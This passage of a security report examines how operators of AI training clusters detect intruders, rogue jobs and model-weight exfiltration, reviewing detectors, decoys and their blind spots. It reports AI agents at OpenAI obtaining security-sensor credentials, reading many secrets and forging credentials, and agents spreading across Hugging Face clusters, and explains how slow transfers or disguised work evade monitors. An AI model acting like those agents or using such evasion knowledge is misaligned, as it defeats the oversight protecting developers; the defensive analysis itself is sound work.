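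Argonne planned to leave its compute nodes without any agent, but that is harder to justify for a cluster that holds secret weights. Compute nodes have access to the checkpoints and run whatever code a user submits. An intruder on a node without an agent can work without leaving a record of commands, so the SOC has to rely on storage and network logs.

Some checks can wait until the job has finished. Guo and colleagues recommend that between jobs, operators verify each node's firmware and important files, reset its GPUs to clear leftover data, and reboot it. This doesn't slow the running job, but it leaves less time for the next one. An intruder who arrives just after a training run begins may have weeks before the next check. Operators can also check nodes when a job restarts after a hardware failure, and they could schedule short checks while the job pauses to save a checkpoint. If all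 the nodes run these checks at the same time, the job waits once instead of thousands of times.

### Monitoring from a DPU

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It can log and filter the server's connections, and an intruder who controls only the server cannot easily switch it off. It can also read the server's main memory directly, without an agent on the server. Vendors promote this as a way to monitor a node without slowing the job.

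To list the running programs from raw memory, the inspection software needs the exact data layout of the server's kernel version. It must then follow links from one record to the next while the server keeps changing them. With the layout, it can find altered kernel code, an unknown kernel module or a process missing from the server's own list. Because it works from snapshots, it may miss a program that starts and ends between two readings. Memory encryption, which some operators use to protect weights, can also prevent it from reading the contents.

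Independent evidence for the principle predates DPUs. In 2004, researchers at the University of Maryland described Copilot, an add-in card that checked a computer's kernel memory from outside. It detected 12 rootkits (programs that hide an intruder inside the operating system) within 30 seconds each and slowed the computer by less than 1%.

Copilot makes the vendors' detection claims plausible, but it looked for changes in the kernel of one ordinary computer. A thief who uses a stolen account and a normal copying program need not change the kernel. The claim that monitoring doesn't slow the job also needs testing on a real cluster, because the DPU shares memory bandwidth with the job. At 50 gigabytes per second, reading all of a node's 2 terabytes of memory would take 40 seconds, so the software has to concentrate on a small part of it. Its value depends on whether that part contains the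 relevant traces.

### Blind spots

*GPUs, the next frontier for security professionals* (Gould, 2026) points out that security software watches programs on the CPU, while the GPU runs its own firmware and code. eBPF can still record the requests that pass between the two. Slides from a 2025 USENIX conference describe attaching probes to the functions that start work on a GPU and copy its memory. Such a probe could record that a program copied 10 gigabytes out of a GPU, but not whether the data were model weights or what the GPU had calculated.

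Edera's *GPU Runtime Security* adds that closed GPU drivers lack the hooks that security tools need, and that these tools cannot observe traffic between GPUs. Edera sells security software, as does Gould's employer, so both have a commercial interest in stressing these limitations. NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver since 2022, which should make new hooks easier to add, but the firmware on the GPU remains closed. Transfers over RDMA can also bypass an agent on the node.

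A thief who takes a checkpoint from storage usually has to log in, start a program and open files, all of which an endpoint agent can record. The agent's blind spots matter more when the thief controls the training program and copies the weights from GPU memory during the run.

The most serious weakness of agents is that they get their information from the kernel, so an intruder who controls it can suppress or falsify events. Holanda Rusu acknowledged that such an intruder could disable or bypass DenyRoot. An agent is therefore most useful before an intruder gains control of the kernel.

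### The agent as a risk

An EDR agent runs with high privileges on every node, and its central console can often send commands to all of them. Anyone who takes over the console may gain the same powers. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security sensors in July 2026, which shows that an intruder can reach this part of a system. The console therefore needs stronger protection than the nodes it controls, with separate administrator accounts and a second person's approval for commands that affect many machines.

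A faulty update can do similar damage without an intruder. On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's agent crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update did not affect Linux, but a month earlier Red Hat had warned customers that the same agent could crash some machines running version 9.4 of its Linux system. eBPF reduces this danger because the kernel checks each program before running it, but the check does not detect whether a valid rule will kill the wrong process.

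Because the nodes in a training job run in sync, a fault that rarely crashes any one node can still stop a large job. If an update crashes one node in 1,000, a 60-node job has a 94% chance of avoiding a crash, while a 10,000-node job has almost no chance. Operators can limit the damage by turning off automatic updates, testing each new version on a few spare nodes under a real training load, and then installing it in small groups between jobs. Urgent new detection rules may not be able to wait for this process, so operators should first run them in alert-only mode.

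## Unusual work and hostile work: identifying what a job is doing

Storage logs and endpoint agents can show what a job did, but a defender still has to judge whether the job was legitimate. Detection systems approach this in three ways.

Misuse detection compares activity with known bad patterns, such as the fingerprint of a cryptocurrency miner or the address of a mining pool, a server that divides mining work among many machines. A match is strong evidence, but Gomez Ramirez and colleagues note that fixed patterns can miss even slight variations on a known attack. Anomaly detection learns what is normal from past records and reports departures from it. It can catch new kinds of attack, but it also reports new kinds of legitimate work. Specification-based detection checks activity against a description of what an account or job is supposed to do. It needs no examples of attacks, but somebody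 has to write the description and keep it up to date.

Expected behavior is easy to specify for an account that only deletes old files, because such an account never needs to read a checkpoint. It is much harder to specify for researchers, because their work changes from week to week.

### Why unusual work is usually harmless

*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén et al., 2025) recorded the programs that 12 volunteers ran on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, over about three months. One volunteer ran 175 different versions of a climate program in 64 jobs. A detector that reported every new program file could have raised 175 alerts about this person. Another volunteer submitted 11,782 jobs that ran only basic system commands, such as those that create and delete directories.

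Faulty jobs are also routine. According to *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024), many German centres look for them by hand. The Max Planck Computing and Data Facility lists jobs that open and close files very often or occupy GPU nodes without using the GPUs. An intruder copying data could leave similar records, but everyday programming mistakes leave them too.

But hostile work can look ordinary. Cryptocurrency mining keeps processors busy, as scientific work does, and people with valid accounts have mined on research computers. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) mentions a 2014 case on a US National Science Foundation machine, and *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) cites reports of others at Harvard and a Russian nuclear laboratory. A thief who runs the team's own training script from a stolen account may leave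 even fewer unusual signs.

### Recognising a program

Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert tried to recognise programs from their power draw. A single sensor at Berkeley Lab measured the total current of a 36-node rack 120 times a second. They ran 12 benchmark programs 50 times each and trained a classifier on eight-second stretches of the recordings. Ten programs ran long enough to test. The table gives results for seven of them, each running alone. Precision is the share of the classifier's identifications that were right, and recall is the share of a program's samples that it identified.

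| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MINIFE | 100% | 100% |
| BT | 94% | 97% |
| MG | 100% | 55% |
| IS | 17% | 100% |
| CG | 50% | 3% |

The method worked best on programs that used a lot of power or had a distinctive rhythm. To imitate a busy rack, Copos and Peisert added together the recordings of several programs. Most programs then became harder to identify, though the classifier could still pick out MINIFE among ten others with precision and recall of about 93%. Each program had the same input on every run, and the classifier could recognise only programs it had been trained on. The study explicitly excluded users who try to avoid detection.

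Copos and Peisert consider their method closer to specification-based detection than to ordinary anomaly detection, because it compares jobs with a small set of known good programs. The method suits many supercomputing centres, where 10 to 50 applications make up 60% to 80% of the work, but it is less suited to an AI research cluster if the staff rewrite their code every day.

SIREN is better at recognizing rewritten code. It loads a small library into each program as it starts and calculates fuzzy hashes, which are fingerprints that change only slightly when a file changes slightly. Unlike the exact checksums at Bath, fuzzy hashes can still match when intruders compile a program separately at each site. On LUMI, SIREN matched a program with an uninformative name perfectly to a known version of the climate program. It also found related versions whose program files had no measurable similarity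 but whose function names were 82% alike.

Most AI researchers use Python, where the program file is only the interpreter, so SIREN hashes the script and lists the packages it imports. But SIREN does not yet cover programs inside containers, a serious gap for AI clusters that run on Kubernetes. The trial included only volunteers, and Jakobsche and colleagues did not test SIREN against anyone trying to hide a program. A copied training script would also match the original perfectly, no matter who ran it.

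### Recognising the type of GPU work

A broader approach is to identify the type of work instead of the program. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine basic GPU readings once a second, including power, memory use and temperature. Their classifier, which learned from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. It mislabelled about 3% of the other work as training.

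This study tested an adversary who adapts. Over five rounds, the researchers devised new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier caught every disguise it had trained on, but it caught the hardest disguise only 43% of the time before training on it. Disguised training across several GPUs was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or more. The tests used at most eight GPUs in one server and did not include an inference service with many simultaneous users.

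*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* used its external power probe to sort work into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. The researchers also tested four fixed disguises. The detector caught the hardest one 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule for it. They did not test a disguise designed to defeat that rule. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be expensive for a company using its own GPUs but would matter less to an intruder using someone else's.

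Both studies were meant to help regulators find undeclared training. They can show a security team that a job is running inference, but not which model it is using or whether anyone approved it. Different programs can also behave alike. *Minos* (Jain and Jiang, 2026) sorted 18 GPU workloads into groups with similar power use and performance. Such groups help a centre manage its electricity, but knowing a job's group does not identify the program it is running.

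### Detecting miners

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-studied kind of hostile job, partly because every miner repeats a few characteristic calculations. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) looked for these calculations in a processor's hardware performance counters (HPC). According to Rahman and Tajdari, Gangwal's team predicted that miners could hide by restricting their activity, but would earn less.

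*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses system calls to detect mining malware. It first identifies a suspicious server and then the process responsible, taking about 85 seconds in total. In tests with 123 real malware samples, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96% for the first stage and 92% for the second. When the miners used only 12.5% or 25% of the processor, a detector based on processor use scored 33%, while CryptoGuard stayed above 97%.

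Those results may not carry over to an AI cluster. The legitimate programs in the test were web servers and databases, not training jobs. The first stage was tested on later seconds of the same kind of recordings used to train it, so its score is little evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar miners. Park and colleagues tested miners that limited their processor use or kept changing their process numbers, but left more advanced evasion for future work.

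Processor and GPU use can mislead in other ways. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, a program imitating a miner kept the GPU's clocks high while the utilisation reading stayed at zero. A rule based only on GPU utilisation would have missed it. The study did not test a miner that adapted to the detector.

Network traffic can also reveal a miner, because a miner normally has to contact its pool. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the timing and size of encrypted packets and reached an F1 score of 0.99. Their system then contacts each suspected pool as a miner would and checks the reply. They report that this step brings the false positive rate below 5%, compared with an industry average of about 30%. However, the ordinary traffic came from 25 users of a conventional network, and the threat model does not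 include miners who change their traffic to evade the classifier.

Mining also produces very little traffic. One of Shi and colleagues' Monero recordings contains about 41 packets a minute. A switch that samples one packet in 1,000 would pick up roughly one every 25 minutes, too few to analyse their timing. On a training cluster, a specification of allowed connections may work better than a classifier. If compute nodes have no reason to contact outside addresses, any connection to a mining pool violates the specification, whatever its traffic pattern.

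High scores in this field also need careful reading. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, found no public dataset of mining in the cloud, so they used two datasets of other attacks. On one, six models scored above 99.5% when tested on the kinds of attack in their training data, but only 77% to 80% when the test included new kinds, some of which they missed completely.

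In the other dataset, the attacks occurred in blocks of time, so the timestamp was almost enough to identify them. One model's F1 score for attacks fell from 0.999 with all the original data to 0.59 with only five features describing behaviour. Chakravorty and Elsayed tested unfamiliar attacks, but not an attacker who responds to the detector.

### Why fault detectors are not intrusion detectors

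Many anomaly detection systems for supercomputers look for failing hardware. Kadel and colleagues tested a recent example, INSIGHT-HPC, on 29 recorded failures and 140 artificial faults in a 118-node cluster, and it reached a precision of 91% and a recall of 82%. None of the test events were intrusions, so these figures do not measure how well it would detect one.

The system is designed to ignore changes that a job explains. In January 2026, a job raised a GPU node's power draw from 690 watts to bursts of about 915 watts. The first stage flagged the rise, but later stages found a routine workload and power readings consistent with it, so the system raised no alert. That was the right decision for a fault detector. But a cryptocurrency miner submitted through the scheduler could also produce power readings consistent with its workload, and a better fault detector would ignore the miner more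 reliably.

INSIGHT-HPC also compares nodes that run the same job, as Lablup did to study failing GPUs. If an intruder runs the same program on every node of a job, the nodes may not differ. INSIGHT-HPC turned this comparison off for a second dataset because the anomaly affected all four nodes of each job.

Some rules for detecting faults would also help detect intruders. The system detected an artificial 130-watt rise in power on an idle node with no scheduled job, and its alert covered the full four hours of the rise. A cryptocurrency miner started outside the scheduler could leave the same trace. But an intruder, unlike a fault, may change its behaviour to avoid detection, and Kadel and colleagues did not test for this.

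Missing GPU telemetry is a useful signal, but it can result from either a GPU failure or an intruder disabling the monitoring, so the security team needs to receive these alerts too. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) examined GPUs at a computing centre in Göttingen that had lost contact with their servers. In every case it processed, some or all of the GPU's telemetry disappeared at about the moment of failure, often without warning in the usual readings.

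### An undeclared inference job

Suppose an AI company allows a researcher to read its frontier checkpoints so she can compare training runs. One evening, a job under her account takes a node with eight GPUs, loads the newest checkpoint and generates text for six hours. She has not declared the job, and no large file leaves the cluster.

Misuse detection would probably not raise an alert. The job uses the company's standard inference program, the account is valid, and the node contacts no known hostile address. The researcher is also on the list of people who may read the checkpoint.

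Whether anomaly detection flags a job depends on what the job is compared with. This job is ordinary for the cluster, because staff often test new checkpoints. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's might correctly label it as inference, but the nine readings it uses would not show which checkpoint the job had loaded. Six hours of generating text might be unusual for this researcher, but it would be just as unusual in the week she started a new project, so an alert based on that alone would be weak evidence.

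Specification-based detection has the best chance if the declaration is detailed enough. Copos and Peisert note that applicants to supercomputing centres usually list the programs they expect to use. Such a list would not help here, because the researcher's project could legitimately use the inference program. If her declaration covered only older checkpoints and no text generation, the storage log and the GPU readings would each be inconsistent with it. A useful declaration for a frontier checkpoint therefore names the checkpoint, the type of work, the number of GPUs, the dates and the destination of any output.

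Researchers will forget to update their declarations, so many mismatches will be innocent. Someone who has stolen an account could also file a declaration in its owner's name, so a second person should approve any declaration that involves frontier weights.

A mismatch would show only that the job was undeclared. If company policy requires a declaration, running an undeclared job is already an incident under NIST's definition, but its purpose is still unknown. The researcher may have skipped the form because she only wanted to check a result, or an intruder may have used her account to get the model's answers, which can be valuable even if the weights never leave the cluster. An analyst can call her and check where the login came from. The prompts would probably be the best evidence of the purpose, but the inference program may not have saved them.

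## Lateral movement: an intruder's logins among legitimate ones

An intruder who reaches a checkpoint has usually passed through other machines or accounts first, and each step gives defenders a chance to notice before the intruder copies out any weights. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) defines lateral movement as using a compromised machine to gain access to another on the same local network. MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of security techniques, also mentions passing through several accounts in its *Lateral Movement* entry. Including accounts matters on Kubernetes, where an intruder can take over new workloads without logging in to a new machine.

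Privilege escalation means gaining higher permissions. It can happen without lateral movement, as when a user becomes root on a login node. Lateral movement can also happen without escalation, as when someone uses a copied key to enter a second node as the same ordinary user. Intruders often alternate between the two. At Hugging Face, for example, root access on one node gave the agents credentials for other clusters.

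A large parallel job can also look like lateral movement, because one node may contact thousands of others within seconds of the job's start. The scheduler's records account for these connections if they run between nodes assigned to the job, under its owner's account, while the job is running. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter arrangement at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where users can open an SSH session only on compute nodes running one of their jobs. This limits which nodes an intruder can reach with a stolen account, and it makes refused attempts worth investigating. But the intruder can still submit a job from that account and gain access to the nodes the scheduler assigns to it.

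### Traces of the main forms

When an intruder reuses an SSH key, the login record may show a familiar key used from an unfamiliar machine, and such a login is worth checking. A burst of login attempts from one machine to every host it has ever contacted is also worth checking, since people normally connect to one server at a time.

Kubernetes workloads use service-account tokens to identify themselves to the API server. Elastic lists traces that a stolen token may leave: a program reads the token file, queries the API server for the token's permissions, requests more tokens, or reads many secrets in quick succession. The token may also be used from an unfamiliar address or client program.

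Each of these calls can be legitimate. *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (2025) points out that the audit log lists individual calls without enough context to distinguish routine administration from an attack. Network rules may not confine the intruder either. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source Kubernetes applications with lateral movement in mind and found 634 network misconfigurations.

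On a shared file system, an intruder can move laterally without logging in anywhere. MITRE's list of lateral movement techniques, as published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, includes tainting shared content, which means altering a file that other people will open. Users' home directories are normally available on every node of a supercomputer, so an altered start-up script runs wherever its owner's next job runs. The login records look normal, so to find the change, a defender has to combine the storage log, which shows one account writing the file, with an endpoint agent's record of another account running it.

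Administrative tools are harder to judge because their purpose is to control many machines. Larroche notes that rules that flag suspicious remote management can raise many false alarms where administrators perform the flagged actions every day. The source of a command is often more informative than the command itself. If configuration changes normally come from two management servers, the same change sent from a login node is suspicious.

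### How a login graph works

A simple detector would report every login between two machines that had not recently communicated. Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) found in *Hopper* that such a detector would have produced more than 24,000 alerts in 15 months at Dropbox, even after they had removed most of the uninteresting logins. Legitimate users can trigger these alerts when they return from holiday, take a turn on call or use a service they rarely need.

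The Hopper system instead looks for a path of connected logins that switches from one user's credentials to another's and reaches a machine the first user could not access. Suppose Alice logs in from her laptop to a build server at 09:00. At 09:40, someone logs in from the build server to a storage server as Bob.

Hopper represents each machine as a point and each login as an arrow. For the 09:40 login, it searches for logins that reached the build server in the previous 24 hours, the maximum session length at Dropbox. It finds only Alice's, so it joins the two logins into one path and names Alice as the "causal user", the person whose machine the path starts from. The credentials changed from Alice's to Bob's along the way. Hopper then checks whether Alice has used the storage server in the past 30 days, as a proxy for whether she is allowed to use it. If she hasn't, it raises an alert.

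The case is less clear if Bob had also logged in to the build server at 09:20, because the later login could be his own. Hopper then measures how rare the path is in three ways:

- the number of past days on which the rarest login before the switch occurred
- the same number for the rarest login from the switch onward
- the number of past days on which any path connected the first machine to the last.

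For each of three measures, Hopper calculates the share of past paths that were more common than the path being scored, then multiplies the three shares. Shares of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 give a score of 0.92. The security team sets an alert budget, such as five a day, and Hopper reports a path only if it would rank among the 150 most suspicious of the past 30 days.

Ho and colleagues tested Hopper on 784 million successful logins among 2,327 machines. The test included one attack by Dropbox's red team (staff who attack the company to test it) and 326 simulated attacks. Hopper detected 309 of the 327, or 94.5%, with about nine false alerts a day. The best earlier system would have produced almost eight times as many false alerts at the same detection rate. Wrong information about a machine or its owner caused nine of the 18 misses. In the other nine, every login followed a route that the real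 user had taken on at least three earlier days.

These are good results, but the team that built the detector simulated all but one of the attacks. Hopper also depends on heavy filtering. It removed more than 16 million automated logins along about 30 routes, and it ignored many logins to service accounts after the security team had approved the list. It assumes that the intruder moves by hand. The attack on Hugging Face, in which software moved between clusters with machine credentials, mostly does not fit those assumptions.

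Hopper's requirement that credentials change is an even greater limitation when the target is model weights. An intruder who steals the account of a researcher with access to the checkpoints doesn't need another account, so Hopper would label the intruder's path benign.

### The Los Alamos data

Most later research uses public datasets, chiefly one that Los Alamos National Laboratory released in 2015. It covers 58 days of activity on about 16,000 machines in the laboratory's ordinary office network, not its supercomputers. The labelled malicious logins all belong to one intrusion that a red team simulated, and nearly all of them came from a single machine.

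Larroche, who works at France's national cybersecurity agency, re-tested three widely cited detectors on this data. Their original evaluations had left out many harmless logins. Two of the evaluations kept only logins that used NTLM, the older Windows protocol that the red team used, but a defender could not have known in advance which protocol an intruder would use. Larroche restored the other remote logins, bringing the total to about 370 million events, of which 702 were malicious.

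The table gives average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well a detector ranks malicious events above harmless ones. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

| Detector | Average precision, original | Average precision, re-test | AUC, original | AUC, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 32.27% | 0.09% | 99.83% | 98.44% |
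| Euler | 5.23% | 0.02% | 99.12% | 97.97% |
| Pikachu | Not reported | 0.00% | 94% | 78.28% |

An AUC of 98% is weak evidence that a detector is useful when malicious events are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless logins would raise about 66,000 false alarms a day on this network. Argus's average precision of 0.09% is hundreds of times better than random guessing, but it corresponds to roughly 1,100 flagged events for each malicious one.

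The second common dataset, from the US defence research agency DARPA, gave a similar result. Earlier studies had counted all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious, including its owner's legitimate traffic. When Larroche counted only actual lateral movement, Argus's average precision fell from 80.74% to 0.01%. Detectors do not need to find every step, because an analyst who investigates one genuine alert can uncover the rest. Even so, Larroche concludes that detecting lateral movement remains an open problem.

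Newer detectors score much higher, but on easier tests. *CyberGFM* (King, Trindade and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on sequences of connected machines, treating each sequence like a sentence. The model learns which machine normally comes next and flags unlikely connections. Its average precision on the Los Alamos data was 76%, compared with 23% for Argus under the same conditions, so the method does seem better.

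However, King and colleagues used only NTLM logins from the first 14 days. They also did not split training and test data by time, because many machines first appear in the records during or after the attack and the model cannot handle machines it has never seen. About one test connection in 700 was malicious, compared with one event in more than 500,000 in Larroche's test. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), published two months after Larroche's study, still cites scores above 90% for earlier detectors and presents its own classifier as comparable, although the paper is mainly about automated containment.

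### From office networks to clusters

Even a detector that passed Larroche's test might fail on a cluster. In an office, people use much the same servers every week, so a login to a new one can be a sign of an intruder. On a cluster, the scheduler may assign a user different nodes every day, so Hopper's check for whether the user has used a machine before would produce constant false alarms. A better graph would treat all the compute nodes open to a user as one destination and keep login nodes, management servers and storage administration separate.

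The graph would also need to include more than logins, because a user on a shared file system can read a checkpoint without logging in to the server that holds it. A useful path might run from a login to a job, then to a service account, and then to a file. The person who submitted the job would be the causal user. A job ID in the storage log would link the job directly to the file.

Clusters make intruders easier to detect in some ways. Most users enter through a few login nodes, so their paths have a clear beginning. Compute nodes rarely need to contact the management zone, so such a connection may be a better signal of intrusion than any rarity score.

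### Past incidents at NCSA

The most relevant evidence from supercomputers comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. In *Security Testbed for Preempting Attacks against Supercomputing Infrastructure*, Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer (2024) studied more than 200 successful attacks there over about two decades, with 25 million related alerts. Their 2025 follow-up, *Dynamic Factor Graphs for Attack Preemption*, gives the exact number as 228.

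NCSA's monitors produce about 94,000 alerts on an average day, of which about 80,000 are repeated scans from outside. Nineteen kinds of alert are critical, such as an unauthorised user becoming an administrator. These reliably indicated an attack, but always came too late to prevent damage. Cao and colleagues therefore looked for short sequences of less serious alerts, and found that a model is most useful after two to four of them. An attack that produces only one alert is over too quickly to stop, and by the fifth, the damage has usually been done.

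In one sequence, the intruder downloads source code over an unencrypted connection, compiles it as a kernel module and erases the traces. This sequence first appeared in 2002 and was still appearing in 2024. The paper reports that 137 incidents, or 60%, included it, but also that the most frequent of its 43 catalogued sequences occurred only 14 times. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the two counts use different definitions.

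The claim that attacks closely resemble each other also needs care, because it is based on the finding that 95% of pairs of attacks share up to a third of their alerts. A third is the upper limit, so many pairs may share far fewer.

Cao (2019), in *On Preempting Advanced Persistent Threats Using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, explains how the model works. It keeps a separate timeline for each user and assigns each event to one of 11 stages, from harmless activity through lateral movement to exfiltration. The stages are hidden, so the model has to infer them. It uses factors learned from past attacks, which take into account how serious an event is, how regularly it repeats and whether it belongs to a familiar sequence. Each factor has the form

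f = exp(q(1 − p)),

where q is how often the pattern occurred at that stage in past attacks, and p is the p-value from a test of whether the pattern is linked to attacks at all. The model ignores patterns with p above 0.05. If q is 0.3 and p is 0.01, the factor is about 1.35. The model multiplies the factors, finds the most probable series of stages, and recommends doing nothing, watching the user more closely or stopping the user.

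In one exercise, only 15 of the day's 97,327 events belonged to the simulated attack. The model recommended stopping the intruder while they were preparing the attack code, just before they would have gained root access. Cao also trained the model on 60 attacks from 2008 and 2009 and tested it on 60 later ones, of which it identified 91.7% before any data loss. In a further test with ten new attacks inserted into live traffic, it stopped eight before they compromised the system and all ten before data left.

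This is stronger evidence for clusters than the office results, because the past attacks were real and the test attacks came later than the training attacks. But the model works only if an attack develops in steps and resembles earlier ones. Cao excludes an insider who does the damage in a single step. The model also treats movement through different accounts as separate attacks, so it can lose track of an intruder who switches credentials, which is the behavior Hopper looks for. A defender could use Hopper's paths to join the accounts before applying NCSA's model.

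### Decoys

A decoy is a credential, file or machine that has no legitimate use. A defender might put a fake private key in an administrator's directory, or a file named like a new checkpoint in a folder that no job reads. Honest users have no reason to touch either, so defenders can alert on any access without a statistical model of normal behaviour. The few false alarms come mostly from curious colleagues and from backup programs and virus scanners, which defenders can exempt by name.

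The meaning of a decoy server's alerts depends on where the decoy is placed. *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) describes a decoy open to the internet that received 12,224 SSH connection attempts, 2,008 of which led to successful logins. Most sessions lasted less than five seconds, which suggests automated scripts. These alerts are genuine but show only that scanning is common on the internet. A decoy inside the management network should receive no connections for months, so even one means that someone has already got in.

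At NCSA, Cao and colleagues placed deliberately vulnerable databases on a segment of the centre's network as bait. They leaked unique passwords for them so that they could tell which leak an attacker had found. Ransomware broke into one database, collected the SSH keys stored there and tried them on every machine in the connection history. The model raised an alarm when the ransomware contacted its operators. Twelve days later, the same scripts appeared in an attack on NCSA's own systems. The warning was valuable, but the decoy made detection much easier, because a database that nobody uses should not be contacting an outside server. The attack was also part of an automated campaign against many targets, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would detect a patient thief.

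Decoy credentials are more likely to catch an intruder who tries more of the credentials in a store. If five of a store's 100 credentials are decoys that look like the rest, an intruder who tries one at random has a 5% chance of choosing a decoy. Trying ten raises the chance to 42%, and trying all of them makes it certain. The agents that read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store would very probably have set off an alarm if a few of those secrets had been decoys and the store had reported each read.

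Decoys miss anyone who already knows where the real files are. An engineer on the training team can go straight to the right checkpoint, and so can a thief who has read the team's documents. A decoy that raises no alert therefore doesn't show that the cluster is free of intruders. Decoys also carry some risk, because an intruder may use a vulnerable decoy machine to attack others. NCSA limited this risk by running its decoy databases in short-lived virtual machines on a private network and blocking new outgoing connections. A false credential is safer if it gives access to nothing.

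### AI agents with valid credentials

Approved AI agents make all these methods harder to use. An agent investigating a failed training job may query hundreds of nodes and read logs in several projects, all through a service account. An intruder exploring the cluster could produce very similar records.

Timing is less useful than it used to be for identifying an intruder. In a 2025 talk, Cao and colleagues treat precisely regular alerts as a sign of a bot rather than a human attacker, but an approved agent is also a program. Elastic reports other signs from the Hugging Face intrusion, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command. These may show that an agent is at work, but not whether anyone authorised its actions. Elastic recommends using them as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking.

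A more useful baseline covers each agent separately. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, filters the API server's audit log by agent identity and raises an alert when an agent uses a new type of command, enters a new namespace (a separate section of the cluster) or makes calls at an abnormal rate. It also treats a sudden rise in refused requests as a strong sign that someone has planted hostile instructions in the agent's input. These rules require a separate identity for every agent, because if ten agents share an account, their combined activity may be so varied that nothing looks new.

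The identity should also be traceable to the person and task that started the agent, much as Hopper identifies a causal user. An agent assigned to debug one job has no reason to list another team's secrets, even if its credentials allow it. Knowing where the activity came from isn't enough. OpenAI's responders, for example, knew the source of the June port sweep and still let the test continue.

Agents may also make decoys less reliable, because an agent told to search a whole file system for the cause of a fault may open a decoy checkpoint and set off a false alarm. Defenders can reduce these alarms by limiting the directories each agent may search. A decoy credential is still a better signal than a decoy file, since an agent might read the credential by accident but would seldom have a legitimate reason to log in with it.

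If an alert is serious, the design calls for one rehearsed action that revokes the agent's credentials, shuts down its workload, cuts its network access and ends its open sessions. Revoking credentials is enough only if every route open to the agent checks them. Revoking credentials would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because they could forge new ones.

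## Exfiltration: stolen weights among large legitimate transfers

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of an environment. It is a small part of a cluster's egress, which is all the data that leaves it, including answers to users, results for partners and new models sent to the data centers that will run them. Some of these legitimate transfers are larger than a theft would be.

Unauthorized copying inside the cluster is not yet exfiltration. An intruder who copies a checkpoint from storage to a data transfer node has caused an incident, but the developer has not lost the weights. Detecting that copy may be the SOC's last chance to prevent the loss entirely.

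Distillation trains another model on the first model's answers, which reproduces some of its abilities without touching the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a document from the developer of the Claude models, the company considers a distillation attack successful if it involves roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on high-risk tasks such as coding. If each transcript takes up 20 kilobytes, 10,000 of them come to 200 megabytes, which is tiny compared with a model's weights. Limits on network traffic would not stop such a small transfer, so developers have to look for distillation in their customers' behaviour.

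### Sizes and transfer times

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte. A training checkpoint is much larger because it includes the optimizer's state, the extra numbers needed to resume training. In one common arrangement, each parameter takes 14 bytes, for a total of about 14 terabytes: 2 bytes for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard everything except the weights. Rounding those to 4 bits each shrinks them to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality.

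The transfer time is the size in bits divided by the rate.

| Rate | 0.5 TB (4-bit weights) | 1 TB (8-bit weights) | 14 TB (full checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 80 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 22 hours | 13 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 130 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 46 days | 93 days | 3.5 years |

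Inside the cluster, weights move too fast for anyone to intervene. Lablup's storage, for example, could deliver a terabyte in about four seconds. Defenders can therefore gain time to respond only at the point where data leaves the cluster.

### Why the total hides a theft

Suppose a cluster's outbound traffic averages 40 gigabits per second, or 432 terabytes a day, and the hourly rate has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 8 gigabits per second. A thief who copies out 1 terabyte evenly over a day adds 0.09 gigabits per second, about a hundredth of one standard deviation.

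An alarm set three standard deviations above the hourly average would go off by chance on about 3.2% of days, if the hourly values vary independently and follow a bell curve. On the day of the theft, the probability of an alarm would be 3.3%.

Hourly figures hide a fast theft almost as well as a slow one. Sending the whole terabyte in 80 seconds raises that hour's average by 2.2 gigabits per second, or 0.28 standard deviations. Readings taken every ten seconds would catch the fast theft, because traffic would more than triple for over a minute, but they would not help detect the slow one.

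Averaging over a longer period makes matters worse. The theft adds a fixed volume V, while the random variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of hours T. Measured in standard deviations, the theft's effect on the total is therefore

V / (σ√T),

where σ is the standard deviation for one hour, here 3.6 terabytes. For 1 terabyte spread over a day, the result is 0.06. Over 100 days, it falls to 0.006.

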